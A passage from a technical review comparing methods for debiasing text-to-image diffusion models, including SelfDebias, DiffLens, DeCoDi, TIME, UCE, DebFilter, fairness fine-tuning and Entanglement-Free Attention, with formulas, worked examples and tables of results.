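The classifier is also a weak point. Parihar and colleagues trained one on real celebrity photographs, but it didn't work on Stable Diffusion's images because they were too different from the photographs. The team had to train another on 10,000 images that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts naming a man or a woman. When Shi and colleagues later tested batch guidance on four jobs, it reduced the race discrepancy only from 0.558 to 0.544. They had to train their own race classifier for this test, and its quality may partly explain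 the small reduction.

### Finding the groups without labels

Korada and colleagues also steer a batch towards an even mix, but their method, SelfDebias, finds the groups itself. They start by generating 2,000 pictures from one prompt and storing each picture's h-space activations.

Grouping these activations directly failed to separate men from women, so Korada and colleagues trained a small network to translate them into CLIP's image space, where similar pictures lie close together. The network learns to turn the activations from any drawing step into a vector close to CLIP's vector for the finished picture and far from its vectors for other pictures. In effect, it estimates early in the drawing process what the picture will look like.

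An algorithm then sorts the translated vectors into clusters. It tries different numbers of clusters and keeps the number that separates the pictures best, usually between two and five. It can then split each cluster further, up to three times, but it doesn't split any group that contains less than 5% of the pictures. Each final cluster has a centre, c_j.

When the user requests new pictures, the program estimates how strongly each one belongs to each cluster. For a translated vector z, the share assigned to cluster j is

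p_j = exp(8 cos(z, c_j)) / Σ_k exp(8 cos(z, c_k))

where cos is the cosine similarity. If z has a similarity of 0.6 to one centre and 0.5 to the only other one, the shares are 0.69 and 0.31.

Averaging these shares over the batch gives a mix P, which the program compares with its target U using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖U) = Σ P_j log(P_j / U_j)

With P = (0.7, 0.3) and an even target, the divergence is about 0.08. It would be zero if P matched the target. As in Parihar and colleagues' method, the program then changes the h-space activations in the direction that reduces the divergence fastest. It does this once per drawing step.

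The target is only loosely "even". A cluster formed after d splits gets a weight of 1/(d + 1), so larger divisions count more than finer ones. If one main cluster stays whole and another splits into three, the weights are 1, ½, ½ and ½. The first cluster gets 40% of the pictures and the other three together get 60%. The target thus depends partly on how the algorithm happened to divide the sample.

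SelfDebias reduced the gender discrepancy on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.317 to 0.009 using just two clusters, which turned out to match men and women. Published figures for the same measure are 0.024 for Parihar and colleagues' method and 0.019 for Li and colleagues' vectors. The differences between the three matter little because all are close to an even split.

A version with more clusters is meant to balance gender, race and age at once. The table compares its fairness discrepancies with those of Parihar and colleagues' supervised method, which treats each attribute separately.

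| Attribute | Unmodified model | Supervised guidance | SelfDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.317 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Race | 0.387 | 0.188 | 0.237 |
| Age | 0.488 | 0.194 | 0.272 |

SelfDebias did worse than supervised guidance on race and age, though it still removed over a third of the discrepancy for each. The supervised figure for race is close to the average of the figures Parihar and colleagues published for doctors and firefighters, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same prompts. Korada and colleagues also write that SelfDebias beat supervised methods on race, age and gender combined, but they had no result for Parihar and colleagues' method on that measure.

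The contents of the clusters help explain the weaker results. In one example, the first cluster was mostly men, the second held people with darker skin, and the third held people with Asian features. The other two each mixed faces that could pass for white or Indian, so balancing the five clusters does not balance white and Indian people within those two. Gender works better because it is the most visible difference between faces in CLIP's space and divides them fairly cleanly.

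The method also can't create a group that the generator rarely draws, because it needs examples to form a cluster. For "a photo of food on a table", most pictures showed only vegetables and a few showed burgers. SelfDebias increased the burgers in a sample from one to five, but couldn't reach an even split without damaging the pictures.

Clusters from the prompt "a photo of a person" can be reused for occupations. Reusing them lowered the gender deviation ratio from 0.86 to 0.06 for librarians, from 0.42 to 0.04 for teachers, from 0.58 to 0.22 for analysts and from 0.78 to 0.18 for doctors. These are good results, but four jobs are too few to show whether bias would be as hard to reduce for construction workers or nurses as it was for Li and colleagues.

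Because SelfDebias works without labels, it can change the balance between kinds of picture that nobody has named. For "a peaceful moment", 20 of 32 pictures originally had no people in them, and SelfDebias reduced this to 16. Someone still has to decide whether the two kinds of picture an algorithm finds should be equally common, and it is unclear why half of all peaceful scenes should include people.

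### Scaling the features behind an attribute

Shi and colleagues' method, DiffLens, uses a sparse autoencoder to break h-space activations into smaller parts before changing them. For Stable Diffusion, the autoencoder has 5,120 features and keeps only the 32 strongest for each activation. Shi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 faces generated from prompts that combined occupations with words for gender, age and race.

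They then look for the features that influence an attribute. A classifier reads the features and estimates, for example, the probability that the person is a man. The method gradually raises the features from a baseline to their actual values and records how sensitive this probability is to each one along the way. The score for feature i is

S_i = (s_i − s_i′) × average slope

where s_i is the feature's actual strength, s_i′ is its baseline and the slope is the change in probability per unit of the feature. If a feature goes from 0 to 2 and the average slope is 0.1, it contributes 0.2 to the probability of "male". DiffLens adds up these scores over 1,000 pictures and keeps the 30 highest-scoring features.

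Shi and colleagues tested whether both parts of the method were necessary by leaving each one out. They used a generator of celebrity-style faces, which had a gender discrepancy of 0.226 before any change.

| How they chose what to change | Original activations | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activity | 0.190 | 0.303 |
| Greatest influence on the classifier | 0.072 | 0.002 |

Choosing the most active features made the bias worse. A feature can be very active in a portrait because it represents something unrelated to gender, such as skin or a plain background. The same problem occurs in language models, where a feature's label doesn't reliably predict the effect of strengthening it.

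For each batch of pictures, DiffLens picks a group at random and multiplies that group's features by a constant β. It then adds only the resulting change to the original activation:

h ← h + Σ (βs_i − s_i) f_i

where f_i is the direction of feature i. Anything that the autoencoder failed to capture therefore stays in the activation.

Shi and colleagues compared DiffLens with earlier methods on their four jobs, using 500 pictures of each. The table shows average fairness discrepancies.

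| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Learned vectors (Li and colleagues) | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| Batch guidance (Parihar and colleagues) | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |

DiffLens was clearly best on gender, with the more common gender making up about 53% of images. It tied with the learned vectors on age and did much worse than them on race. Part of its advantage may come from tuning, since Shi and colleagues set β separately for each group, an adjustment that Li and colleagues' vectors don't have. They used 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, 3 for old people, 5 for Black people and 1.5 for Asian and Indian people.

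Multiplication may also explain some of the trouble with race. If a "Black" feature has a strength of zero while the model draws a white firefighter, multiplying it by β leaves it at zero, however large β is, so the feature can't change the picture. DiffLens also allows adding a constant to the feature, which would avoid this problem, but Shi and colleagues used multiplication in these tests. They attribute the weak results to the complexity of race as a category and to imbalances in the data.

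The features also show what the model associates with gender. Shi and colleagues found features for short hair and moustaches, and one for a side pose that affected both age and gender because the pose often appears in pictures of older men. Strengthening "male" features could therefore produce equal numbers of men and women while making the men look more stereotypical.

### Simpler methods that leave the layers alone

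Kupssinskü and colleagues' DeCoDi steers the noise estimates instead of the activations inside the network, much as Fair Diffusion does. At each step, after a short delay at the start, it uses

ε = ε₀ + g(ε_p − ε₀ − γ)

where ε₀ and ε_p are the estimates without and with the prompt, and g is the usual guidance strength. The term γ is mainly a multiple of ε_b − ε₀, where ε_b is the estimate for a description of the over-represented group. GPT-4o wrote these descriptions. The one for elderly chief executives includes wrinkles, grey hair, glasses and a stooped posture.

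DeCoDi pushes images away from a group without aiming for a target mix, so it easily overshoots. Its two human labellers found that the share of generated chief executives who were elderly fell from 56% to 0.5%, while the share who were young rose from 1% to 87.5%. The deviation ratio for age rose from 0.48 to 0.81. Generated nurses went from almost all women to mostly men.

Other attributes changed too. Pushing away from old age reduced the share of chief executives who were white from 94% to 53%. Pushing away from "female" reduced the share of nurses who were young from 72% to 10%, perhaps because the description included "young female". Some of these changes make the mix more diverse, but the user didn't ask for them and can't control them.

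Applying DeCoDi to a random half of the pictures would fix much of the overshoot. Going by the published figures, about 56% of the nurses would be women, and the chief executives would be about 28% elderly, 28% middle-aged and 44% young. Kupssinskü and colleagues didn't test this, but it would need no extra training.

In *Latent Directions*, López Olmos, Neophytou and colleagues (2024) change only the random noise from which the picture starts. With Stable Diffusion XL, they generated 50 pictures each from "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", with some extra words about style, and saved the unfinished versions halfway through the 50 drawing steps. They then used a linear classifier to find the direction d that best separates the two sets. To draw a doctor, the program adds a multiple of d to the starting noise.

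The share of women among doctors rose from 0% to 52% in 100 pictures. The program pushed all 100 pictures towards "woman", so the mix is nearly even only because the push worked on about half of them, which isn't quite what the method was meant to do. The same direction had little effect on three other jobs, with shifts of 8 percentage points for firefighters, 3 for engineers and 2 for librarians. López Olmos and colleagues expect better directions to help.

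A direction for darker skin was more reliable. It raised the share of Black men from 8% to 95% for "a photo of a man", and the share of Black women from 1% to 79% for the equivalent prompt for women. A user could choose the mix by applying such a direction to only some of the pictures.

### What each method needs from the user

Besides access to the generator's drawing process, the six methods need different things from the user.

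| Method | What the user specifies | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | A prompt with and without each concept | 1,000 pictures and 10,000 training steps per concept |
| Batch guidance | The groups and the target mix | A classifier trained on labelled pictures, 10,000 of them for gender in Stable Diffusion |
| SelfDebias | One general prompt | 2,000 pictures, a translation network and clustering |
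| DiffLens | The groups and a strength for each | 100,000 pictures for the autoencoder, plus a classifier |
| DeCoDi | A description of the over-represented group | None |
| Noise directions | A pair of prompts, a drawing step and a strength | About 50 pictures per prompt |

Parihar and colleagues labelled Stable Diffusion's pictures using the word in the prompt, rather than having a person check each one. Their method and Li and colleagues' are therefore more similar than they seem, since both depend on the generator drawing a man when prompted to draw one.

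Korada and colleagues timed three of the methods on the same type of graphics processor. Preparation took 2.9 hours per attribute for batch guidance, 4.3 hours per attribute for the learned vectors and 3.6 hours per family of prompts for SelfDebias. Drawing one picture took 1.8 seconds with the unmodified model, 2.9 seconds with batch guidance, 3.0 seconds with the learned vectors and 3.3 seconds with SelfDebias. The 3.0 seconds for the learned vectors is surprisingly high, since adding a stored vector takes very little computation. The extra time may come from the particular code the researchers used.

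For a known attribute such as gender, the learned vectors are probably the easiest of the h-space methods to use. They work on single pictures, and the user can raise their strength for a job whose pictures stay skewed. SelfDebias makes more sense for finding out what varies in a set of pictures, so that a person can decide whether any of it needs correcting.

### Generators without an h-space

Transformer-based generators lack an h-space, so it is less obvious where to intervene. Korada and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, using the vectors for the image tokens instead, which represent small regions of the picture. This would require choosing which layers to use and finding a way to condense the long list of vectors. Shi and colleagues also leave transformers to future work.

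Gender seems to be readable from these models' activations. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) trained a gender classifier on activations from the middle layer of Flux and of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, then used it to search for neutral-sounding prompts that produce skewed pictures. Batch guidance needs this kind of classifier, but reading gender from a layer doesn't prove that changing that layer's activations will change the picture.

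*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) criticises earlier work for intervening at places chosen by rule of thumb, such as the middle of the U-Net or all the cross-attention layers. Its method measures how well an external classifier can tell an attribute's values apart at each layer, and steers only the layers where the classifier does this best.

*FairFlow* (2026) is the most direct attempt to reduce bias in a transformer by steering. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text and image vectors pass through the network together and influence each other, so the meaning of "doctor" can change from layer to layer. The researchers ran the model with a neutral, a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped prompt, and measured how close the neutral text was to the other two at each layer. They conclude that a neutral prompt becomes associated with a demographic group mainly in a few layers, which they call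 semantic binding hubs, where text and image reinforce each other. FairFlow learns a small set of vectors for each attribute and adds them only at those layers. If this account is right, it would help explain why a neutral prompt vector doesn't guarantee a balanced mix of demographic groups in the images.

Steering transformers also works for purposes other than debiasing. Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransport*, trained a small network that takes CLIP's vector for a concept and produces the settings needed to steer an image generator towards it. A new concept takes a fraction of a second, where earlier steering methods need seconds to minutes. They tested it on three generators, including two transformers, Nitro-1-PixArt and FLUX.2 [klein]. Each activation a becomes

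(1 − λ)a + λ(w ⊙ a + b)

where w and b are the settings, ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number, and λ runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the full effect. In paired comparisons, human judges chose its pictures about twice as often as those made by putting the concept in the prompt.

The 158 test concepts were properties of the whole picture, such as an artistic style or a colour palette. The method applies the same change everywhere in the image, and Maiorca and colleagues do not address edits to only one part. A doctor's gender is a property of one part of the picture, so changing it with the same settings might alter the room as well as the person. The generators also needed only one to four drawing steps. When there are more steps, the typical activations shift from one to the next, and a single fixed change may no longer fit them.

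## Rewriting the weights that link words to pictures

Unlike steering, which has to be repeated for every picture, an edit to the weights is made only once. Most work on such edits targets the denoiser's cross-attention layers, because a few matrices there translate each word into visual content.

### Keys and values

A cross-attention layer multiplies the vector c for each word by two matrices, which give the word's key, W_K c, and its value, W_V c. It measures a word's relevance to a region of the picture by comparing the key with a query computed from that region. The more relevant the word is, the more of its value the layer mixes into that region. Roughly, the key of "doctor" controls where the word has an effect, and the value controls what appears there.

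*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) edits these matrices because keys and values depend only on the text. They stay the same at every denoising step and for every seed, so one can calculate an edit's effect on them without generating a picture. The key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4's 16 cross-attention layers make up 2.2% of the denoiser's weights.

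### From "roses" to "blue roses"

Orgad and colleagues' method, TIME, starts from a pair of prompts such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder lets words influence each other, so the vector for "roses" in the second prompt already carries some information about blue. TIME discards the vector for "blue" itself. It then changes each key or value matrix W so that the plain "roses" gives nearly the same result as the "roses" from the blue prompt. The new matrix W′ minimises

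Σ ‖W′cᵢ − Wcᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

where cᵢ is the vector for a word in the first prompt and cᵢ* is the vector for the same word in the second. The last term penalises changes to the matrix, and a larger λ makes the edit weaker. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best W′ directly, so no training is necessary. Editing all 16 layers took about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

An edit should affect related prompts but not merely similar ones. If an edit makes the prompt "a dog" produce green dogs, puppies should turn green too, but cats shouldn't. Over 104 edits, the share of pictures showing the new attribute rose from 12% to 69% for related prompts. But for prompts that should have stayed the same, the share of correct pictures fell from 90% to 68%.

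To reduce gender bias, Orgad and colleagues moved "a CEO" towards "a female CEO", and moved 34 other occupations towards the less common gender in the same way. A full edit would reverse the stereotype, so they searched for the λ that made about half the pictures for "A photo of a CEO" show women. Across the occupations, λ ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks. The edited weights are the same for every picture, so an even mix depends on the starting noise leading to a woman in about half the pictures and a man in the rest.

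On other prompts, such as "A CEO laughing", the average deviation ratio fell from 0.57 to 0.28. The share of women rose from 2% to 50% for farmers and from 4% to 35% for chief executives, but fell only from 100% to 92% for nurses. For teachers, it fell past an even split, from 85% to 35%.

Adding "male" or "female" to the prompt at random did better, with a ratio of 0.14, which is close to what chance alone would produce with 40 pictures per measurement. But the effect of an edit can adapt to the rest of the prompt. After Orgad and colleagues edited "physician", the prompt "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women, whereas adding words at random might produce the prompt "a pregnant male doctor". Prompts that specified a gender also mostly worked. After edits towards men, 99.7% of pictures of "a female [profession]" showed women. After edits towards women, the success rate for requests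 for a man fell from 94% to 88%.

These results come from editing one occupation at a time. When Orgad and colleagues edited all the occupations at once, using a single λ, the ratio fell only to 0.48, because the edits interfered with each other. For example, making software developers more female also made chief executives more female.

### Choosing what to preserve

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, addresses this interference by listing the concepts that should stay the same. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, use a list E of concepts to edit and a list P of concepts to preserve. The new matrix minimises

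Σ_E ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W′cⱼ − Wcⱼ‖²

The first sum pulls each edited concept towards its new target vᵢ*, and the second keeps each preserved concept at its old result. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W′(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ) = Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P Wcⱼcⱼᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the matrix in brackets gives W′. The inverse exists only if the listed vectors cover every dimension of the text encoder's space. To guarantee this, Gandikota and colleagues also preserve one artificial vector for each dimension. If the preservation list contains only these artificial vectors, UCE is the same as TIME.

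A toy example shows why the list matters. Suppose word vectors have two numbers, and one output of the layer measures maleness with the weights W = (1, 0). "Doctor" is (1, 0), so its maleness is 1, and the edit should reduce this to 0. "Tree" is (0, 1), and its maleness should stay at 0. The new weights (w₁, w₂) must minimise w₁² + w₂², which gives (0, 0). "Father" is (0.6, 0.8) and is on neither list. With the new weights, its maleness falls from 0.6 to 0.

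Adding "father" to the preservation list adds the term (0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ − 0.6)², and the best weights become (0.18, 0.24).

| Weights | Doctor | Tree | Father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "Tree" preserved, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tree" and "father" preserved, (0.18, 0.24) | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

"Father" now keeps half of its maleness, but "doctor" also keeps some and "tree" gains some, because two weights can't meet three conflicting requirements. Real text vectors have hundreds of numbers, which makes such conflicts easier to avoid, but editing one word still affects words with similar vectors. A preservation list for a gender edit should therefore include words that are gendered by definition, such as "father" and "queen", as well as unrelated objects. The list may also have to be long. When Gandikota and colleagues removed the styles of 10 artists from a model,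 they had to preserve at least 500 others to leave the remaining styles almost unaffected.

### Repeating the edit until the mix is right

The formula needs a target vᵢ* for each occupation. UCE takes the occupation's own vector and adds a multiple of each attribute:

vᵢ* = W(cᵢ + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …)

Here a₁ might be the vector for "male" and a₂ the vector for "female". The right multiples are unknown at the start, so the program finds them by trial and error:

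1. It generates sample pictures for each occupation, and CLIP labels them.
2. It sets each α in proportion to the gap between the desired share and the current one. If 90% of doctors are men and the target is 50%, the multiple for "male" is negative and the one for "female" is positive.
3. It applies the formula to all the occupations still on the edit list.
4. When an occupation comes within five percentage points of its target, the program moves it to the preservation list, so that later edits disturb it less.

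The published algorithm subtracts the desired share from the current one, which would strengthen the majority unless the step size is negative. Given the results, this is probably a notation error. Each edit takes less than a minute once the targets are known, but generating the sample pictures takes extra time.

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on 36 occupations in Stable Diffusion, with 250 pictures of each. The table shows gender deviation ratios.

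| Occupation | Unmodified model | TIME | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Writer | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Counsellor | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Average of all 36 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

On average, the more common gender's share fell from about 83% to 61%. Tuning each occupation separately seems to help with occupations such as construction workers, which Li and colleagues' learned vectors barely changed. But only 10 of the 36 occupations ended within the five-point tolerance in this test, and three that had been fairly balanced became more skewed. Later edits may have disturbed occupations that were already on the preservation list, or the samples used for tuning may have been too small.

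UCE can also handle attributes with more than two groups, which TIME can't. Gandikota and colleagues showed more varied pictures after a race edit but did not count the pictures by race, because they considered automatic race labels too unreliable. Li and colleagues made that count and found that UCE reduced the average deviation ratio for race from 0.56 to 0.21. In a later test on faces by Korada and colleagues, UCE lowered the gender discrepancy from 0.317 to 0.028, but it lowered the discrepancy for combinations of race, age and gender only from 0.385 to 0.314.

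Correcting several biases at once is difficult partly because the attributes carry other biases. Gandikota and colleagues found that 48% of the images generated for "a black person" showed men, compared with 96% for "a native american person". Increasing the share of Native American people among images of doctors could therefore also increase the share of men.

### When the prompt contains another biased word

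Editing "doctor" does not correct bias introduced by other words in the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues point out that "person" produced 50% men but "successful person" produced 88%. Li and colleagues' tests with and without "successful" show how much the added word matters.

| Average deviation ratio | Unmodified model | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Gender, with "successful" | 0.70 | 0.52 |
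| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Race, with "successful" | 0.48 | 0.35 |

With "successful" in the prompt, UCE lost most of its benefit for gender. Eleven occupations were more skewed than in the unmodified model. The ratio for bakers, for example, was 1.00 with UCE and 0.64 without it. The figures 0.22 and 0.52 are not fully comparable, because Li and colleagues copied the first from the original UCE paper and got the second by running the code themselves. The ratio for race, which had no published figures to copy, also rose, from 0.21 to 0.35.

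The extra word can undo the correction in two ways. "Successful" has its own key and value, which can directly make the image more masculine. It also changes the text encoder's vector for "doctor", so the edited matrix receives a different vector from the one used to calculate the edit. Adding "successful" to the edit list might fix this case, but nobody can list every word that might appear in a prompt.

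Despite these limits, UCE remains a common point of comparison for direct weight edits. *PIU* (2026), which studies how to make a generator forget a particular person's face, calls UCE a standard reference for adapting concept removal to that task.

### Correcting the values without touching the weights

*DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) also changes the values but leaves the matrices as they are. It compares a neutral prompt, such as "a person who works as a firefighter", with one that names the less common gender. During the first two drawing steps, it calculates the value for "firefighter" that would make each cross-attention layer's output match the output for the gendered prompt. It then finds a single change to the word's vector that comes close to producing all those values.

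The changes were similar across occupations, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.7 and 0.85. Lee and Kim therefore averaged the changes for chief executives, firefighters and drivers into one fixed offset. The program adds this offset to the word for the person in any prompt, or subtracts it to depict men instead of women. In "a doctor and a nurse", it can add the offset to "doctor" and subtract it from "nurse".

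The user also chooses how many pictures to change. Changing half of them reduced the deviation ratio in Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 0.98 to 0.03 for electricians and from 0.95 to 0.05 for nurses. It had little effect on the ratio for some other jobs, such as labourers (0.97 to 0.88) and janitors (0.97 to 0.87).

For accountants, the ratio rose from 0.10 to 0.57, as one would expect from changing half the pictures of an already balanced job. If half the accountants are women and half of those become men, only a quarter are still women, which gives a ratio of 0.5. A user therefore has to measure each job before choosing the proportion. With a proportion of two thirds, women made up between 61% and 67% of the people in ten mostly male jobs, so users can control the proportion well when the offset itself works.

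### Training towards a target mix

Fine-tuning can change the weights based on the finished pictures instead of the keys and values of chosen words. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) generate a batch of pictures, crop the faces and use a classifier to estimate each person's group. They then assign target groups so that the batch would match the desired mix with as little change as possible.

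Suppose the classifier gives four doctors' faces probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 of being male, and the target is an even mix. The method treats the target genders as four coin flips and assigns any "female" results to the faces with the lowest probabilities of being male. The last face gets the target "female" with a confidence of 0.94, because the chance that at least one flip comes up "female" is 15 in 16. The third face gets the same target with a confidence of only 0.69, because at least two flips must come up "female". The second and first faces get the target "male", with confidences of 0.69 and 0.94. Training ignores targets whose confidence is below a threshold, so it doesn't push unclear cases toward either gender. Like Parihar and colleagues' batch guidance, this method mostly changes the faces that need the least alteration, but here the change becomes part of the model.

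Other parts of the training objective keep the faces realistic and keep each picture similar, as measured by CLIP and DINO, to what the original model would generate from the same noise. The penalty for changing a picture is strongest when the person already belongs to the target group and weakest on the faces that have to change.

Training on finished pictures requires working backwards through every drawing step to find how each weight affected the result. When Shen and colleagues did this calculation exactly, the resulting changes to the weights became so large and erratic that a test run made no progress in 1,000 rounds. They had to use an adjusted calculation instead.

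The method reduced gender and racial bias for occupations, including in prompts with new styles and settings, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting". It could also aim for 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race. UCE also lets users set any target share, so it escapes Shen and colleagues' criticism that TIME and several other methods give no control over the mix. The more important difference is that fine-tuning can learn from whole prompts and doesn't depend on a list of words to edit, but it needs far more computation and depends on the classifier's judgements.

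Shen and colleagues got the best balance between lower bias and image quality by training the text encoder and leaving the denoiser unchanged. Orgad and colleagues had less success with training the text encoder, which they tried as an alternative to TIME. The training took ten minutes, affected unrelated prompts more than TIME did and often produced incoherent pictures. They trained the encoder only to reproduce the desired keys and values, with a general penalty on large weights. Shen and colleagues directly penalised unwanted changes in the pictures, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

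### Permanent edits and changes at run time

An edited model generates a picture as quickly as the original, whereas the h-space methods that Korada and colleagues timed are noticeably slower. The difference in speed matters for a service that produces millions of pictures. DebFilter also works at run time, but it should add little delay because adding a stored offset takes almost no computation.

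A permanent edit is also harder to bypass. Gandikota and colleagues note that users of an open model can easily disable a filter that runs as separate code, whereas an edit to the weights is part of every copy of the edited model. This protection is weak if the original weights are still available for download.

The main disadvantage is inflexibility. The same weight edit applies to "a doctor" in an advertisement and in a historical scene, although the two may need different mixes. Someone who has only the edited file can't recover the original weights, and changing the target mix requires a new edit. An operator could store several versions of the key and value matrices, which are a small part of the model, and swap them between requests. This would be practical for a few fixed settings, but not for a system like Nizam and Davis's, which looks up a separate target for each prompt.

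Shen and colleagues also tested a compromise in which they left the model's weights unchanged and trained just five extra vectors, which the program puts in front of the encoded prompt. This alone greatly reduced gender bias, and an operator can leave the vectors out when a prompt calls for a particular group.

TIME and UCE may also need changes to work with newer generators. Both rely on a word having the same vector at every drawing step. In Stable Diffusion 3, the vector for "doctor" depends partly on the unfinished picture, so an edit calculated from the text alone would be less exact.

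## What debiasing does to the rest of the picture

Published tests differ on how much Li and colleagues' learned "male" and "female" vectors damage pictures. Li and colleagues reported that image quality stayed about the same. Using 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, they measured an FID of 15.98, against 14.09 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. Park and colleagues later tested the gender and race vectors on COCO captions for pictures without people, where a correction for gender or race should change nothing. The FID between the new pictures and the original model's pictures was 15.78 with the gender vectors, 21.66 with the race vectors and 41.65 with both. None of the other methods they tested scored above 11.65.

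### How both results can be true

Li and colleagues used FID to compare each model's pictures with real photographs, while Park and colleagues used it to compare the edited model's pictures with the original model's. Suppose two numbers describe the average content of a set of pictures, and all the sets have the same spread, so that FID is the squared distance between their averages. If real photographs average (0, 0) and the original model averages (3.75, 0), the original model's FID against real photographs is about 14. An edited model that averages (0, 4) has an FID of 16, which is almost as good. But the FID between the two models is 3.75² + 4², or about 30.

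The square root of FID behaves like an ordinary distance, so the FID between two models that score 14.09 and 15.98 against the same photographs could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 60. Li and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out the large changes that Park and colleagues found.

For edits that remove nudity, Gandikota and colleagues reported FID against both real photographs and the unmodified model's own pictures. An earlier method, ESD-u, scored 14.16 against real photographs, slightly better than the unmodified model's 14.49, but 3.73 against the unmodified model's pictures. Their own method, UCE, scored 14.84 and 1.82. UCE therefore looks better for keeping the model's output unchanged, although ESD-u looks better for realism.

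The two studies probably didn't test the same vectors either. Li and colleagues list their FID among those of "safety approaches", so they most likely measured it with the vectors that suppress sexual and violent content. For gender and race, they give only the CLIP text score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. On prompts about people at work, it fell from 27.51 to 27.33 with the gender vectors and to 27.19 with the race vectors. On captions without people, Park and colleagues found larger drops, from 26.17 to 24.80 for gender, 23.82 for race and 22.45 for both. The pictures matched their captions less well, so some of the change they measured was harmful.

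The absence of people explains little of the disagreement. When Park and colleagues used the full set of 30,000 captions, many of which mention people, the FIDs were almost as high, from 14.32 to 39.04. An operator could avoid changing landscapes by using the vectors only when a prompt mentions a person, but the background behind the person could still change.

### The man and his house

Park and colleagues call this problem attribute entanglement, and their main example is the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Stable Diffusion's images matched the prompt but showed men from a narrow range of racial backgrounds. UCE and the learned vectors both produced more Black and Indian men. They also changed the house's materials and style, and gave some groups houses in worse repair. Counting the men by race would show an improvement, although the new pictures link race to poverty in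 a way the old ones did not.

Both methods can affect the rest of the picture. The learned vectors change the whole h-space grid, including the parts that represent the background, and they may have picked up the surroundings that the generator tends to draw around a demographic group. UCE changes what a word contributes wherever the denoiser uses that word, which sometimes includes areas outside the person.

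The house example is striking, but it comes from selected pictures rather than a count. Park and colleagues measure how much backgrounds change across 36 occupations. Those measurements don't show whether the changes make one group look poorer than another, because a repainted wall and a collapsed roof can both lower the score. Testing that would require people to rate the houses without seeing their owners.

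### Adding attention only where there is a person

To keep the background intact, Park and colleagues developed Entanglement-Free Attention, or EFA, which adds a small module to some of the denoiser's cross-attention layers. For each region of the picture, such a layer gives every word a relevance score. EFA adds the words for a randomly chosen group, such as "female person", and the module predicts their scores from the unfinished picture:

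output = softmax([QKᵀ/√d, A(z)]) [V, V_a]

QKᵀ/√d holds the scores of the prompt's words, and A(z) holds the scores predicted for the added words from the activations z. V and V_a are the corresponding values. Softmax turns the scores into weights for these values by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose that in the region of the face, "photo" has a score of 0, "doctor" has 2 and the module gives "female" 3. "Female" then gets a weight of 0.71 and strongly affects the face. If the module gives "female" −5 in the region of a bookshelf, its weight there is below 0.001 and the shelf hardly changes, a difference between regions that a vector added everywhere can't produce.

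The module has to learn where the added words belong and how much they are needed. Park and colleagues first generated 2,000 pictures for each group, using prompts such as "a female person", and had another program mark the outline of each person. They then added noise to the pictures and trained the module in two situations:

- The picture shows a woman and the prompt is "female person". No correction is necessary, so the training penalises any attention to the added words.
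- The picture shows a woman but the prompt is "male person". The module has to help the denoiser recover the woman despite the wrong prompt, and the training penalises attention to the added words outside her outline.

In the second situation, the error to be reduced is

‖M ⊙ (ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y_cf))‖²

where M is 1 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere, ε is the added noise, ε_θ is the denoiser's estimate of it with the module switched on, and y_cf is the wrong prompt. Only the module learns, while the generator's own weights stay fixed. The combination teaches it to do little when a nurse already looks female and more when a doctor looks male. Drawing a new picture doesn't require an outline.

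The table shows results for gender on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first two columns give deviation ratios for plain prompts and for prompts that name a setting, such as "a carpenter in a workshop". PSNR covers the area outside the person, and DINO similarity covers the whole picture, both for plain prompts.

| Method | Bias, plain | Bias, with setting | PSNR | DINO | FID without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
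| Unmodified model | 0.71 | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| Concept Algebra | 0.59 | 0.69 | 21.1 | 0.82 | 2.41 |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 0.48 | 0.56 | 22.6 | 0.81 | 1.92 |
| UCE | 0.34 | 0.49 | 21.0 | 0.76 | 11.65 |
| Learned vectors | 0.26 | 0.31 | 17.2 | 0.62 | 15.78 |
| EFA | 0.06 | 0.06 | 32.5 | 0.92 | 0.23 |

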